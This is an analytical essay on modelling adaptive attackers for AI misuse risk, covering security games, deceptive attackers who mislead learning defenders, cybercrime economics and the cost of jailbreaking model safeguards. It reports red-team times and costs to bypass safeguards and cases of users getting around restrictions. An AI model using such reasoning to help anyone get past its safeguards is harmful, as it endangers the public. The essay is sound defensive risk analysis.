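Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attackers see the ranking. They carry out the third, because the defenders may be ready for the top two and the bottom two are probably too difficult. Their response makes the ranking wrong, since the two attacks that the experts thought most likely now have no chance of happening.

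Other attackers might have no idea what will work, and so try whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then be self-fulfilling, even a random one. An analyst who knows that attackers will read the ranking still can't correct for its effect without knowing whether they will avoid the attacks at the top or try them.

Both examples assume that attackers can find out what the experts think. DHS kept its results secret, though attackers can often guess a defender's priorities from its spending. A ranking also reveals much more than a total. Terrorists who learned that the government expected 50 deaths a year from bioterrorism would have little idea what to do differently.

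Attackers can also make an estimate ambiguous even if they don't know it exists. Suppose an attack's chance of success changes daily and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Attackers who strike as soon as the chance reaches 50 per cent will wait two days on average and succeed 75 per cent of the time. Those who hold out for 90 per cent will wait ten days on average and succeed 95 per cent of the time. The defences are the same in both cases, so "the probability of success, given an attack" is ambiguous unless the analyst specifies how patient the attackers are.

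### Attackers who can find out more

Brown and Cox's main example works even if the attackers never learn what the defender thinks. A terrorist has the resources for only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has a 60 per cent chance, and both sides know this. Without any defence, either attack kills a million people if it succeeds. The defender can spend the whole budget on one attack, which cuts the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the deaths from either attack to 200,000. The terrorist cares only about succeeding, so the defences don't affect the choice.

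With only this information the terrorist will choose B, and the defender should spend everything on B. But suppose the terrorist can first find out for certain whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, in which case the terrorist uses B and succeeds. There is a 40 per cent chance that it wouldn't, and then the terrorist tries A, with a 30 per cent chance of success. These are the expected deaths in each case:

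| Defence | Terrorist can't check B | Terrorist can check B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Everything on A | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

If the terrorist can check, defending B alone saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000, which is 36,000 more than defending only against the attack that looks best today.

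The result depends on how much the terrorist can learn. If checking could change B's chance of success only to 40 or 80 per cent, and A's only to 25 or 35 per cent, B would always be the better attack and the defender should concentrate on it. The defender therefore needs to model only what terrorists might learn that could change their choice.

Brown and Cox also suggest that better-informed attackers may be less of a threat. If the terrorist can check both attacks, there is a 28 per cent chance that neither would work and no attack takes place. This reduces the number of attacks, but only by removing ones that would have failed. The chance that at least one of the two would work is 72 per cent, so without defences the expected toll rises to 720,000, from 600,000 when the terrorist can't check anything.

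The example is a good argument for including what attackers can learn. Brown and Cox use probabilities to show that splitting the budget is better, so the example isn't an argument against probabilities. An analyst who wasn't sure whether the terrorist could check B could also assign a probability to that. If that probability is q, the expected toll is 60,000 + 120,000q for defending B alone and 120,000 + 24,000q for splitting the budget. Splitting is better if q is above 62.5 per cent.

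Brown and Cox doubt that defenders can estimate q reliably. They would rather list the probabilities that the evidence allows and limit the damage under the worst of them, an approach called robust optimisation. They accept that an analyst could instead model what attackers may learn, but they object to analysts who assign a probability of attack and do no further analysis.

### Records that mix different attackers

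Records of past attacks can mislead too. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, the defender has counted 2,111 attacks of two types and can afford to strengthen the defences against one type. The defender sees only the bottom row of this table:

| Attackers | Attack A: successes | Attack B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (0.50) | 10 of 11 (0.91) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (0.05) | 100 of 1,000 (0.10) |
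| All together | 505 of 1,100 (0.46) | 110 of 1,011 (0.11) |

B is easier than A for both elite and ordinary attackers. A looks about four times as likely to succeed only because elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks, while ordinary attackers carried out nearly all of the B attacks. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

If the defender strengthens the defences against A and everyone switches to B, attackers of both kinds will succeed about twice as often as they did with A. The defender's spending will have raised the share of all 2,111 attacks that succeed from 29 to 49 per cent.

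It is unclear why elite attackers chose A a thousand times if B works so much better for them. Perhaps chances to carry out B are rare, or A does more damage. That reason might still hold, in which case fewer would switch. The defender can't tell from the table because, as Brown and Cox argue, past success rates reflect who chose which attack as well as how hard each attack is.

In a letter to the journal, Ezell and a colleague complained that these were toy examples that nobody had shown to work on a realistic scale, and said that intelligence analysts obviously take terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have.

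Both replies are logically correct, but a counterexample shows only that a method can go wrong, not how often it does. Brown and Cox addressed frequency with evidence that experts' probabilities for political events and conflicts tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. They also cited a US military project to forecast crises. Its builders found that they could nearly reach their target of 80 per cent accuracy with a crude model that mostly predicted that current conflicts would continue, and so missed new conflicts and the ends of existing ones.

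### Working out what an attacker would choose

The simplest of the critics' proposed replacements keeps DHS's tree but models the decisions from the terrorist's point of view. At each of the terrorist's decisions, the analyst replaces the experts' probabilities with the assumption that the terrorist takes the branch with the highest expected damage. The defender's actions become the uncertain events, since the terrorist can't be sure of them.

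Suppose that an attack on a building would kill 1,000 people on average and an attack through the water supply would kill 300. The terrorist chooses the building. If the defender protects the building so that an attack there would kill only 200, the terrorist switches to the water supply and kills 300. The protection saves 700 lives, rather than the 800 it would save if the terrorist didn't react. The defender can predict both choices without estimating the probability of each target, because the terrorist picks whichever attack would kill the most people.

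A second model from the National Research Council's committee chooses the defences as well. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is available. The defender looks for the investment d that achieves

minimum over d of the maximum over a of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a)]

where a is the attack and mitigation is the most damage that the defender can then prevent. The committee assumed that attackers would notice large investments. It thought that the government might gain by hiding how well it could treat victims, but only if knowing this would lead attackers to choose differently.

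These models assume that the attacker wants exactly what the defender fears. Stackelberg security games drop that assumption. The defender commits to a plan, and the attacker observes it and does whatever best serves their own goals. The plan can include random choices, so an attacker may know that guards patrol a terminal on half of all days but not whether they will be there tomorrow. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) report in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service all use schedules based on such games.

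Gan and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B and nothing from a failure. If the guard is at A with probability c and otherwise at B, the attacker expects 3(1 − c) from attacking A and c from attacking B. These are equal when c is three-quarters. When c is just below that, the attacker still prefers A, even though the attack succeeds only about a quarter of the time.

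A defender who knew nothing about the attacker's preferences would do best to follow the worst-case plan and guard each target half the time. This attacker would then go to A and succeed half the time. Planning around the attacker's preferences cuts the defender's expected loss from a half to about a quarter, provided the defender is right about them.

Standard games assume that each side knows the other's payoffs. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed in 2009, lets the defender be unsure of them. Banks had also served on the National Research Council's committee. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes the method as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that doesn't assume common knowledge. The defender puts probabilities on the attacker's aims and beliefs, works out what each possible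 attacker would do in response to a given defence, and adds up the results. The probability of attack on a target is then

P(attack on i, given defence d) = P(i is the attacker's best choice, given d)

In the example with one guard, suppose the defender thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the attacker gains 3 from A, and a 20 per cent chance that the attacker gains 1 from either target. If the guard spends just under three-quarters of the time at A, there is an 80 per cent chance that the attacker will choose A. If the guard spends 90 per cent of the time there, either kind of attacker will choose B, so the chance of an attack on A falls to zero. The first plan is the defender's best. It gives the attacker about a 35 per cent chance of success, compared with 50 per cent under the worst-case plan.

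This answers the committee's main criticism, because the probability of attack is now an output and changes with the defence. It also takes into account DHS's objection that terrorists act on the damage they expect, since the defender models the attacker's beliefs. But the defender still has to estimate those beliefs. If the estimate is wrong, and the attacker doesn't mind which target to hit, the attacker will attack B and succeed almost three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time under the worst-case plan.

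### Learning from attackers who lie

Gan and colleagues show how an attacker can mislead a defender who tries to infer attackers' preferences from their behaviour. In their example, the attacker who gains 3 from A behaves for a while as if both targets were equally valuable. The defender learns these false preferences and guards each target half the time. The attacker can then attack A without breaking the pretence, and expects to gain 1.5 instead of 0.75. The defender's expected loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

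The defender would have lost the same amount with the worst-case plan. Gan and colleagues prove that in this kind of game, one of the attacker's best lies always leads the defender to the worst-case plan, which the defender could have worked out without learning anything. A clever liar can therefore remove all the benefit of learning, but a lie that leads to this plan can't leave the defender worse off than assuming the worst from the start.

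The defender can counter this by committing to a rule for using what it learns. Suppose it announces that whenever the two targets seem equally attractive to an attacker, it will guard A 50 per cent of the time and B 49 per cent. To keep pretending, the attacker would now have to attack B, for an expected gain of 0.51. It would gain 0.75 by behaving honestly, so it no longer benefits from this lie.

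Gan and colleagues assume that the learning period is short enough to ignore and that the attacker keeps up the pretence afterwards. A single organisation that plans to attack for years might behave like this, but unconnected criminals probably wouldn't, because each would have to give up money now to make later attacks easier for others.

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a defender can learn when attackers keep changing. The number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one hits can vary from round to round in whatever way is worst for the defender. The paper measures the defender's regret, which is how much worse the defender does in total than the best single plan in hindsight. Over T rounds, its method keeps expected regret below a constant times √T. The bound on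 average regret per round is therefore proportional to 1/√T, which makes it ten times smaller after 10,000 rounds than after 100.

This is an impressive result for a defender who can't predict the attackers at all, but it requires the defender to know what each type of attacker wants and the attackers to choose their best targets in every round. Low regret also doesn't mean low harm, because the best single plan may still be a bad one. If the attacker in Gan and colleagues' example kept pretending, the defender could have almost no regret by this measure and still lose twice as much as against an honest attacker.

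### Which criticisms apply to AI misuse

The objection to treating decisions as random events matters least when there are many attackers who act separately. An insurer can predict roughly how many burglaries a city will have, even though it can't predict whether a particular burglar will break into a particular house. The same is true of phishing and other common cybercrimes. These estimates go wrong when many attackers change their behaviour together, for example because someone has published a jailbreak. The objection applies fully to biological attacks planned by a few organised groups, because there are too few attackers to average over.

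AI developers have also partly met the demand that probabilities should be outputs. In the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, the time needed to get past the safeguards comes from a red team that adapts to them, but the number of attempts and the order of requests are still inputs. The National Research Council recommended red teams as a fairly cheap way to find out what defenders have overlooked, but warned that they don't directly show how to divide money between defences. The uplift model helps with that by turning a red team's results into expected harm, as long as attackers don't switch to a route the red team never tested.

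Brown and Cox's example of the terrorist who can check first applies quite directly. Someone who wants help with a weapon can try several models and jailbreaks before committing to a plan. Suppose there are three routes, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of working. An attacker who must choose one blindly has a 10 per cent chance of success, while one who can test all three has a 27 per cent chance. A developer that relies on the success rate of an average attempt will therefore greatly underestimate the chance that an attacker who can test first will succeed.

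However, Brown and Cox's terrorist does the research in secret, while anyone who tests a jailbreak on a hosted model has to show it to the developer. The developer can't see tests on other companies' models, or anything someone does with a downloaded model.

Patience also helps attackers against hosted models. Anthropic predicted that effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At that limit, the safeguards look 80 to 90 per cent reliable on average, but they would hardly hinder an attacker who needs only one session and can wait for a day when a jailbreak is available. A risk model therefore has to include how long attackers will wait as well as how long they will work.

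DHS planned to repeat its assessment every two years, whereas the developer of a hosted model can revise its estimates whenever its staff find a new jailbreak. Such revisions answer the complaint that the estimates go out of date, provided that the developer notices that attackers have adapted and reacts before an attacker can finish. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the developer had about two months to notice.

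A developer that updates its probability estimates from its own records should analyze different kinds of attackers separately. If experts mostly use one jailbreak and novices another, the experts' choice may look more effective in the combined records even if the other works better for both groups. Sorting accounts by skill would reveal this, although there will always be few records of skilled attackers who avoid notice. The developer should also be more suspicious of patterns that a single well-resourced group could have staged than of patterns from thousands of unrelated users.

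Learning from experience helps much less against catastrophes. Chen and colleagues' defender improves over many rounds and can tolerate losing some of them. A developer can learn this way from failed jailbreaks and minor frauds, which are frequent, but it can't wait for several epidemics to find out which pathogen attackers prefer. It has to rely on a theory of what attackers want, or assume the worst about their choice of pathogen while still using probabilities for the rest.

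## Whether cost deters attackers

Security researchers theorize that most internet criminals want money, and so will give up an attack that costs more than it earns, even if nobody has found a way to block it. If people who might misuse AI are equally sensitive to cost, a safeguard that only slows them down could prevent a great deal of harm.

### Why most people escape

Most internet users neglect basic precautions, yet the majority seem to get through each year unharmed. This is surprising if security is only as good as its weakest link. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain it in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Herley also asked "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" in *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*

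In Florêncio and Herley's best example, someone who knows the name of a bank customer's dog may occasionally be able to get into that customer's account. But a criminal who wants to rob a million people this way has to find out the names of a million dogs, which would cost far more than the information is worth.

Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* traces the puzzle to mistaking a sufficient defense for a necessary one. Herley imagines a defender, Alice, and an attacker, Mallory, who has a list of possible attacks. Blocking every attack on the list is sufficient to keep Alice safe, but it is necessary only if Mallory will keep going until he has tried them all. Herley points out that attackers can't do this to everyone. There were about two billion internet users when he wrote, so even two million attackers would have been outnumbered a thousand to one.

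If everyone needs complete protection, then any effort short of perfection is worthless, and nobody can say that one precaution matters more than another. Herley accepts that hardly anyone believes this. He objects that the usual qualification, that people should protect things according to their value, doesn't tell them which attacks they can ignore.

### The profit condition

Herley's answer starts from what a thief needs to stay in business:

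average gain per attack − average cost per attack > 0

The average gain has to include attacks that fail. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money, which is often the hardest part. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so someone who steals a bank password usually needs a "money mule", a person who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a way the bank can't undo. Because a mule is useful only once or twice, thieves run short of mules long before passwords, and stolen passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

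The condition rules out no attacks if the gain is infinite or the cost is zero, and Herley says that Alice would then have to block everything. He argues that neither happens in financial crime. If sending spam cost nothing, spammers would send enough to overwhelm all other internet traffic.

How quickly costs grow as a criminal attacks more people also depends on the type of attack. In a scalable attack, such as a phishing email sent to millions, doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. In a targeted attack, such as researching one person's life to guess a password, the cost rises in proportion to the number of people attacked. Herley thinks everyone needs to defend against scalable attacks, because they reach everyone. However, few kinds of attack are scalable, and those that are tend to be conspicuous, which alerts defenders and attracts competing criminals.

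An attacker who spends hours on each victim has to choose victims worth much more than average. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley notes that fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth, because a few very rich people raise the average. A targeted attacker seeking wealth will ignore nearly everyone else, however careless they are.

### Finding a worthwhile victim

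Even when there are plenty of profitable victims, the attacker has to find them. Suppose that only 1 person in 10,000 is a viable target, meaning that the attack would work and earn more than it cost. Suppose also that the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker can look for signs of a good victim, such as a job or an address. If d is the share of people who are viable and T is the success rate the attacker needs, Bayes' theorem gives approximately

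P(sign | viable) ÷ P(sign | not viable) ≥ T/d = (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500

The sign has to be 500 times more common among viable victims than among everyone else. In a population of 10 million there would be 1,000 viable victims. Even if all of them showed the sign, the attacker could afford only 20,000 attacks, so no more than 19,000 of the other 9,999,000 people could show it too. That is 0.19 per cent of them. (The exact ratio is 526, so Herley's approximation is close.)

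Few tests are nearly that good. Herley cites figures for mammograms, which detect about 94 per cent of breast cancers and give a false alarm for about 6.5 per cent of healthy women, a ratio of 14.5. A sign that accurate would pick out 940 of the viable victims along with about 650,000 other people, so only about 1 attack in 690 would succeed.

The problem gets worse as viable victims become rarer. Herley says that if certain signs make an attacker 90 per cent sure of a victim when 1 person in 100 is viable, the same signs would make the attacker only 0.09 per cent sure when 1 in 100,000 is. He exaggerates the drop, because his approximation doesn't work for probabilities as high as 90 per cent. The correct figure is about 0.9 per cent, which is still roughly a hundredfold drop. In the published version of the paper, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, he concludes that making profitable targets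 ten times rarer generally cuts the attacker's returns by more than ten times.

Criminals also need many past victims to learn which signs to look for, and they can't get them without finding victims first. Herley suggests making their task even harder, for instance by creating fake bank accounts that waste their time.

### What attackers do with software flaws

Records of real attacks support the idea that criminals avoid unnecessary work. In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams analysed attacks that the security company Symantec had recorded on more than a million computers. When a computer was attacked twice, the second attack was more likely to use the same flaw as the first than a different one, unless more than two years had passed between them. Allodi and colleagues explain this by the fixed cost of building a new tool, which gives a criminal little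 reason to replace one that still works on enough people.

Criminals who tamper with chip-and-PIN payment cards, which requires physical access, are a reported exception and update their methods quickly. Mass attackers may therefore be slow to update theirs because many computers remain open to old attacks, and they might work harder if defenders fixed the old vulnerabilities.

AI has recently made software flaws much easier to find, which provides a test of whether cost deters attackers. By mid-November 2026, organisations had catalogued more than 100,000 flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). The security company VulnCheck, which made the count, thinks researchers found most of them with AI. It says the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, or 1,363 flaws (Cornelißen,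 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, explains that VulnCheck gets the 1.4 per cent by dividing the number of flaws newly known to be exploited by the number newly published in the same period. Many of the exploited flaws are months or years old, so the figure isn't the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used. It therefore doesn't show that attackers ignore almost everything available to them, and it supports Herley less strongly than it seems to. The ratio fell from 2.7 per cent in late 2023 to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. In those last six months, the number of published flaws grew by 45 per cent and the number of newly exploited ones by only 10 per cent.

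In the first half of 2026, attackers didn't keep up with the growing number of published flaws. They used about 200 within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in the two previous years. Garrity also found that they had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI's help, or 1.3 per cent, so these flaws were no more attractive to attackers than others.

Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. If November's total of 1,363 is comparable, the monthly rate has more than doubled since June. By comparison, VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list in all of 2025. Even if attackers exploit a constant share of flaws, the number of attacks grows rapidly when the total number of flaws does.

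Google's researchers, who use a much narrower count, also found an increase. They recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, *Google*, 2026). In June, the researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) found that the number of flaws needing urgent attention was staying flat while the total surged. The year's total has since passed their forecast by more than half, and the number needing urgent attention may no longer be flat.

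The low share shows that attackers are selective, but not that cost protects the people they select. An attacker who needs only one good flaw is not hindered by ignoring 70 others.

### How AI changes attackers' costs

Attackers have also become faster. Garrity found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. According to Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future, the average fell from 72 hours to 24 (Carrier Management, 2026). These figures are too far apart to measure the same thing, but both fell sharply.

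AI may be part of the reason. Google's researchers told Greig that attackers may be using it to compare software before and after a patch, which reveals a flaw they can exploit on systems that haven't been patched yet. An AI agent discovered one such flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and one group of attackers targeted it within four days of its publication and five more within a week. AI can also make the attack itself faster. Carrier Management notes that OpenAI's agents took hours to break into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, while a human would probably have needed weeks.

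More fundamentally, AI can give each victim individual attention at very low cost. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers used to have to choose between tailoring an attack to one valuable target and using a generic attack on millions of ordinary ones, and that a language model could let them tailor attacks to millions of people. Ransomware usually locks every victim's files and demands a payment to unlock them. With a language model, a criminal could instead search each victim's messages for whatever that person would pay most to keep secret.

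Carlini and colleagues used language models to search half a million emails from employees of the energy company Enron. One model discovered, without human help, that an executive was having an affair. In a search for passwords, the best models found over 600 with a precision above 95 per cent, while a conventional tool found just over 300 with a precision below 70 per cent. The conventional search cost $1.50, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. A thief would therefore profit more from using the models if each password was worth more than about 40 cents.

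Cheaper attacks also weaken the obstacle of finding victims. The success rate T that an attacker needs is the cost of an attack divided by the gain from a successful one. Suppose that a success earns $2,000 and that, as before, 1 person in 10,000 is viable:

| Cost per attack | Success rate needed | How much more common the sign must be among viable victims |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 20 | 500 times |
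| $10 | 1 in 200 | 50 times |
| $1 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 times |

At $1 per attack, a sign as accurate as a mammogram is more than accurate enough to make attacking profitable. The attacker would pay about $650,000 to attack everyone who showed the sign, collect $1.88 million from 940 victims and keep about $1.2 million. The other 650,000 people would have to deal with an attack that nobody would have made at $100.

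In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought AI would do little for states and other sophisticated attackers, because models were still worse than experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Claude Mythos Preview made that judgement out of date less than a year later.

An AI developer can use safeguards to try to push the cost back up. The time that the AI Security Institute's experts needed for a biological jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. At $100 an hour, that is an increase from about $17 to $700, which may deter a bored teenager but would hardly deter a ransomware gang.

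Skill also lowers the cost of an attack. Timm and colleagues give an average cost of $58 for Grok 4.5, assuming that attackers combine techniques at random. About 6 per cent of random combinations worked, compared with 77 per cent of those chosen by experts. A skilled attacker would therefore pay much less than the average, while a complete beginner without FAR.AI's tools might pay more.

For criminals, a jailbreak is a fixed cost that they can spread over many victims. Suppose it costs $14,000, FAR.AI's lower estimate for the best-protected models. A fraudster who makes $5 from each victim would recover the money after 2,800 victims. If the developer notices and patches the jailbreak after 1,000, the fraudster loses $9,000 and has to start again. Herley observes that any cost that grows with the number of victims makes an attack unscalable. Bans and quick patches impose such a cost, so they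 may do more against profit-seeking criminals than making the first jailbreak a little harder to find.

### Attackers who don't need a profit

Herley claims only that cost restrains financial crime. He calls the traditional model, in which the defender has to block everything, "appropriate in high-assurance settings", and he leaves open who is most at risk from attackers with other motives. Several parts of his argument don't apply to someone who wants to use AI to kill thousands of people.

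Such a person doesn't have to recover what they spend. If an attack costs $30,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of success, a thief would need a prize of more than $3 million to make it worthwhile. Someone who places an enormous value on a massacre may find the same odds acceptable, and if that value has no clear limit, they will accept almost any odds. This is Herley's case of infinite gain, in which the profit condition rules out no attacks. Someone planning a massacre may also be satisfied with one success, whereas a thief depends on the average result of many attacks.

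A mass murderer also has little trouble finding viable victims, since almost any crowded place would do, whereas a fraudster has to find the 1 person in 10,000 who will pay. The murderer also doesn't have to turn success into money, which is the main difficulty for a bank thief.

Developers of the most capable AI models also face more attackers than ordinary internet users do. There are a thousand users for every attacker, so any one user is fairly safe. Only a few companies offer the most capable models, so each is a target for everyone who wants to misuse one. A user who neglects an unlikely attack will probably come to no harm, but a developer that neglects it has to hope that nobody in the world tries it.

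Herley also expects defenders to make mistakes and correct them. He suggests prioritising attacks that are clearly making money, and he accepts that defenders will judge this partly in hindsight. That approach is sensible for credit-card fraud, where banks can absorb the losses while they learn, but unacceptable when the first successful attack might kill thousands of people.

Even an attacker who places no limit on the value of success has limited time and money. Someone may be willing to spend ten years and $10 million on a weapon but have only six months and $20,000. An attacker may therefore be stopped because the attack isn't worth the time and money it requires, or because they don't have enough of either. The profit condition covers only the first case. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues covers both because it uses experts' estimates of how long attackers will actually keep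 trying, and leaves it to those experts to consider why attackers would stop.

A safeguard's effect on an attacker who never loses interest depends on how much of the attacker's money or time it uses up. A jailbreak that costs $14,000 would take nearly half the budget of a novice with $30,000. If getting past a safeguard takes 7 hours, an attacker with 1,000 hours would use less than 1 per cent of them. But it was an expert who took 7 hours, and an amateur might need far longer or never succeed.

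Attackers have other scarce resources. Someone with poor scientific training may not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one without testing it in a laboratory, where each failure uses up materials and time. Every purchase and every suspicious request also raises the chance of arrest. Even attackers who are willing to die may want to avoid arrest before the attack, because it would end the plan.

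A shared jailbreak removes only some of these costs, because everyone who wants a biological weapon still has to do their own laboratory work. Cost is therefore likely to hold back biological attacks for some time after a jailbreak becomes public. It protects much less against attacks that need only software, because AI can also reduce the cost of the later steps.

### What terrorists do when defences improve

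Aircraft hijacking provides some of the best evidence on whether making attacks harder or riskier deters violent people. In 1973 the United States began screening all airline passengers for weapons. The economist William Landes estimated the effect in 1978, using American records from 1961 to 1976. There were 11 hijackings between 1973 and 1976, and he estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more without screening and with hijackers no more likely to be caught than in 1972.

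Hijackers responded to a higher risk of failure and arrest. But many American hijackers of that period wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, and they expected to survive. They were closer to Herley's criminals than to people who want to cause as many deaths as possible. Landes also counted only hijackings, so his estimate can't show whether would-be hijackers turned to other crimes.

In 1993, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined this question using quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model in which a change in one kind of attack could affect the others. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose, as did assassinations. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell and assassinations again rose.

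This is good evidence that terrorists adapt to defences, though not that every prevented attack turns into another one. Enders and Sandler compared periods before and after each measure, so other events around the same time could have affected the results. They also counted incidents, and the additional assassinations may do less harm than the hijackings they replace. Most of the groups in their data had political aims that they could pursue in several ways, whereas someone fixated on causing an epidemic may have no satisfactory substitute.

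The value of an AI safeguard depends heavily on what the substitute is. In this invented example, 10 people a year want to use a model to start an epidemic, and each has a 1 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people. A safeguard makes that model useless to them:

| What the attackers do instead | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Use another company's model that is just as helpful | 1,000 |
| Build bombs, each with a 50 per cent chance of killing 20 people | 100 |
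| Give up violence | 0 |

The safeguard works equally well in every row, but the number of lives it saves ranges from zero to 1,000. If the attackers turn to bombs, it prevents 90 per cent of the deaths even though none of the attackers gives up violence. If they turn to another model, it saves nobody until that model's developer improves its safeguards too. Developers therefore have more to gain by working together to restrict access to the most dangerous abilities than by each protecting only its own model.

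Separating the benefits of a defence can avoid some confusion. CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California, describes a framework by Robin Dillon, Richard John and colleagues for valuing defences against terrorists who adapt. It divides the benefit into fewer attempts, a lower chance that an attempt gets through, and less damage if one does. The researchers applied it to equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles. For an AI developer, a filter mostly reduces the chance that an attempt gets through, while the prospect of a ban or a police visit may reduce the number of attempts. Red-team tests can measure the filter's effect, but not how many attempts real attackers would make, because testers are paid to keep trying.

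### What people who give up can tell a developer

A developer could look for signs of deterrence in its own records. Suppose 1,000 users ask for help with a weapon, the model refuses, and none asks again from the same account. This is encouraging evidence about most users who make such requests, but the developer can't see whether they lost interest, opened a new account or went to another company's model. The records also include people who were joking, curious or testing the model and would never have attacked anyone.

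Even if all 1,000 really gave up, the developer would have learned little about the most determined attackers. If 1 such user in 100,000 would persist for years, there is a 99 per cent chance that a group of 1,000 contains nobody that persistent. A well-organised group such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, might also avoid making an obviously suspicious request.

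If a developer has evidence that casual attackers give up, it can fairly claim to have prevented the harm they would have done. To claim that it has reduced the harm from committed attackers at all, it needs evidence that they would run out of time, money or skill, or be caught, before succeeding.

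## How rare, highly capable attackers count

In the invented example with three classes of attacker, the 100-hour safeguard stops everyone except the people who will spend 1,000 hours getting past it. Its benefit therefore depends on how often such people appear, which is the hardest number in the example to determine.

### One attacker a year or one a century

Keep everything else in the example the same, and let λ be the average number of persistent attackers a year. Without a safeguard, the casual and committed attackers together cause 0.2 expected catastrophes a year, and the persistent ones cause 0.2λ. The 100-hour safeguard does nothing about the persistent attackers, so

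share of catastrophes prevented = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2λ) = 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

With one persistent attacker a year, the safeguard halves expected catastrophes, as before. With one a century, it cuts them from 0.202 to 0.002 a year, or by 99 per cent.

Even a long record leaves the rate of persistent attackers uncertain. If they came once a decade on average, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 30 years, so 30 years without one would be only just enough to rule out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence.

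This uncertainty matters more for deciding whether to release a model than for deciding whether to use the safeguard. If highly capable attackers appear once a century rather than once a decade, the share of catastrophes prevented rises only from 91 to 99 per cent, so a developer would probably want the safeguard either way. But the expected number of remaining catastrophes falls from 0.02 to 0.002 a year. If a regulator allowed 0.005, the developer could release the model only at the lower rate of attackers.

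Persistent attackers may also do more harm when they succeed. If each catastrophe they cause is k times as bad as one caused by other attackers, the share of expected harm prevented is 1 ÷ (1 + kλ). An attacker who strikes once a century and kills 100 times as many people causes as many expected deaths as one who strikes every year and kills the usual number. An analyst who is sure that such attackers are rare therefore still has to estimate how much harm one of their attacks would do.

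### What a billion users implies

A popular model has so many users that even very unusual people are probably among them. If each user independently has a chance q of being a persistent attacker, the chance that N users include at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For a service with a billion users:

| Share of users who are persistent attackers | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
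| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | over 99.9% |

Nobody could tell these shares apart by studying a sample of users, but at the lowest share such an attacker is unlikely to exist, and at the highest one almost certainly does. This supports the worst-case approach, because with this many users, an attacker who sounds far-fetched may well exist.

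The formula overstates the chance of at least one attacker if attackers work in groups. If the expected number of attackers is ten but they always come in teams of ten, the expected number of teams is one, and the chance of at least one team is about 63 per cent. Each team would presumably be more dangerous than a lone attacker.

It also matters whether q measures the presence of capable people or attempts by them. Suppose that one user in a million has the skills to cause a catastrophe with the model's help. A billion users would include about 1,000 such people, so the developer could be practically certain that some were present. But if only 1 in 10,000 of them wanted to kill large numbers of people, and only a tenth of those tried in any given year, there would be one attempt a century on average. If each attempt had a 0.2 chance of success, the expected rate would be 0.002 catastrophes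 a year.

Skilled people whose work could contribute to a weapon use these models. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists got around its regional restrictions to use Claude for biological research with possible military applications. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

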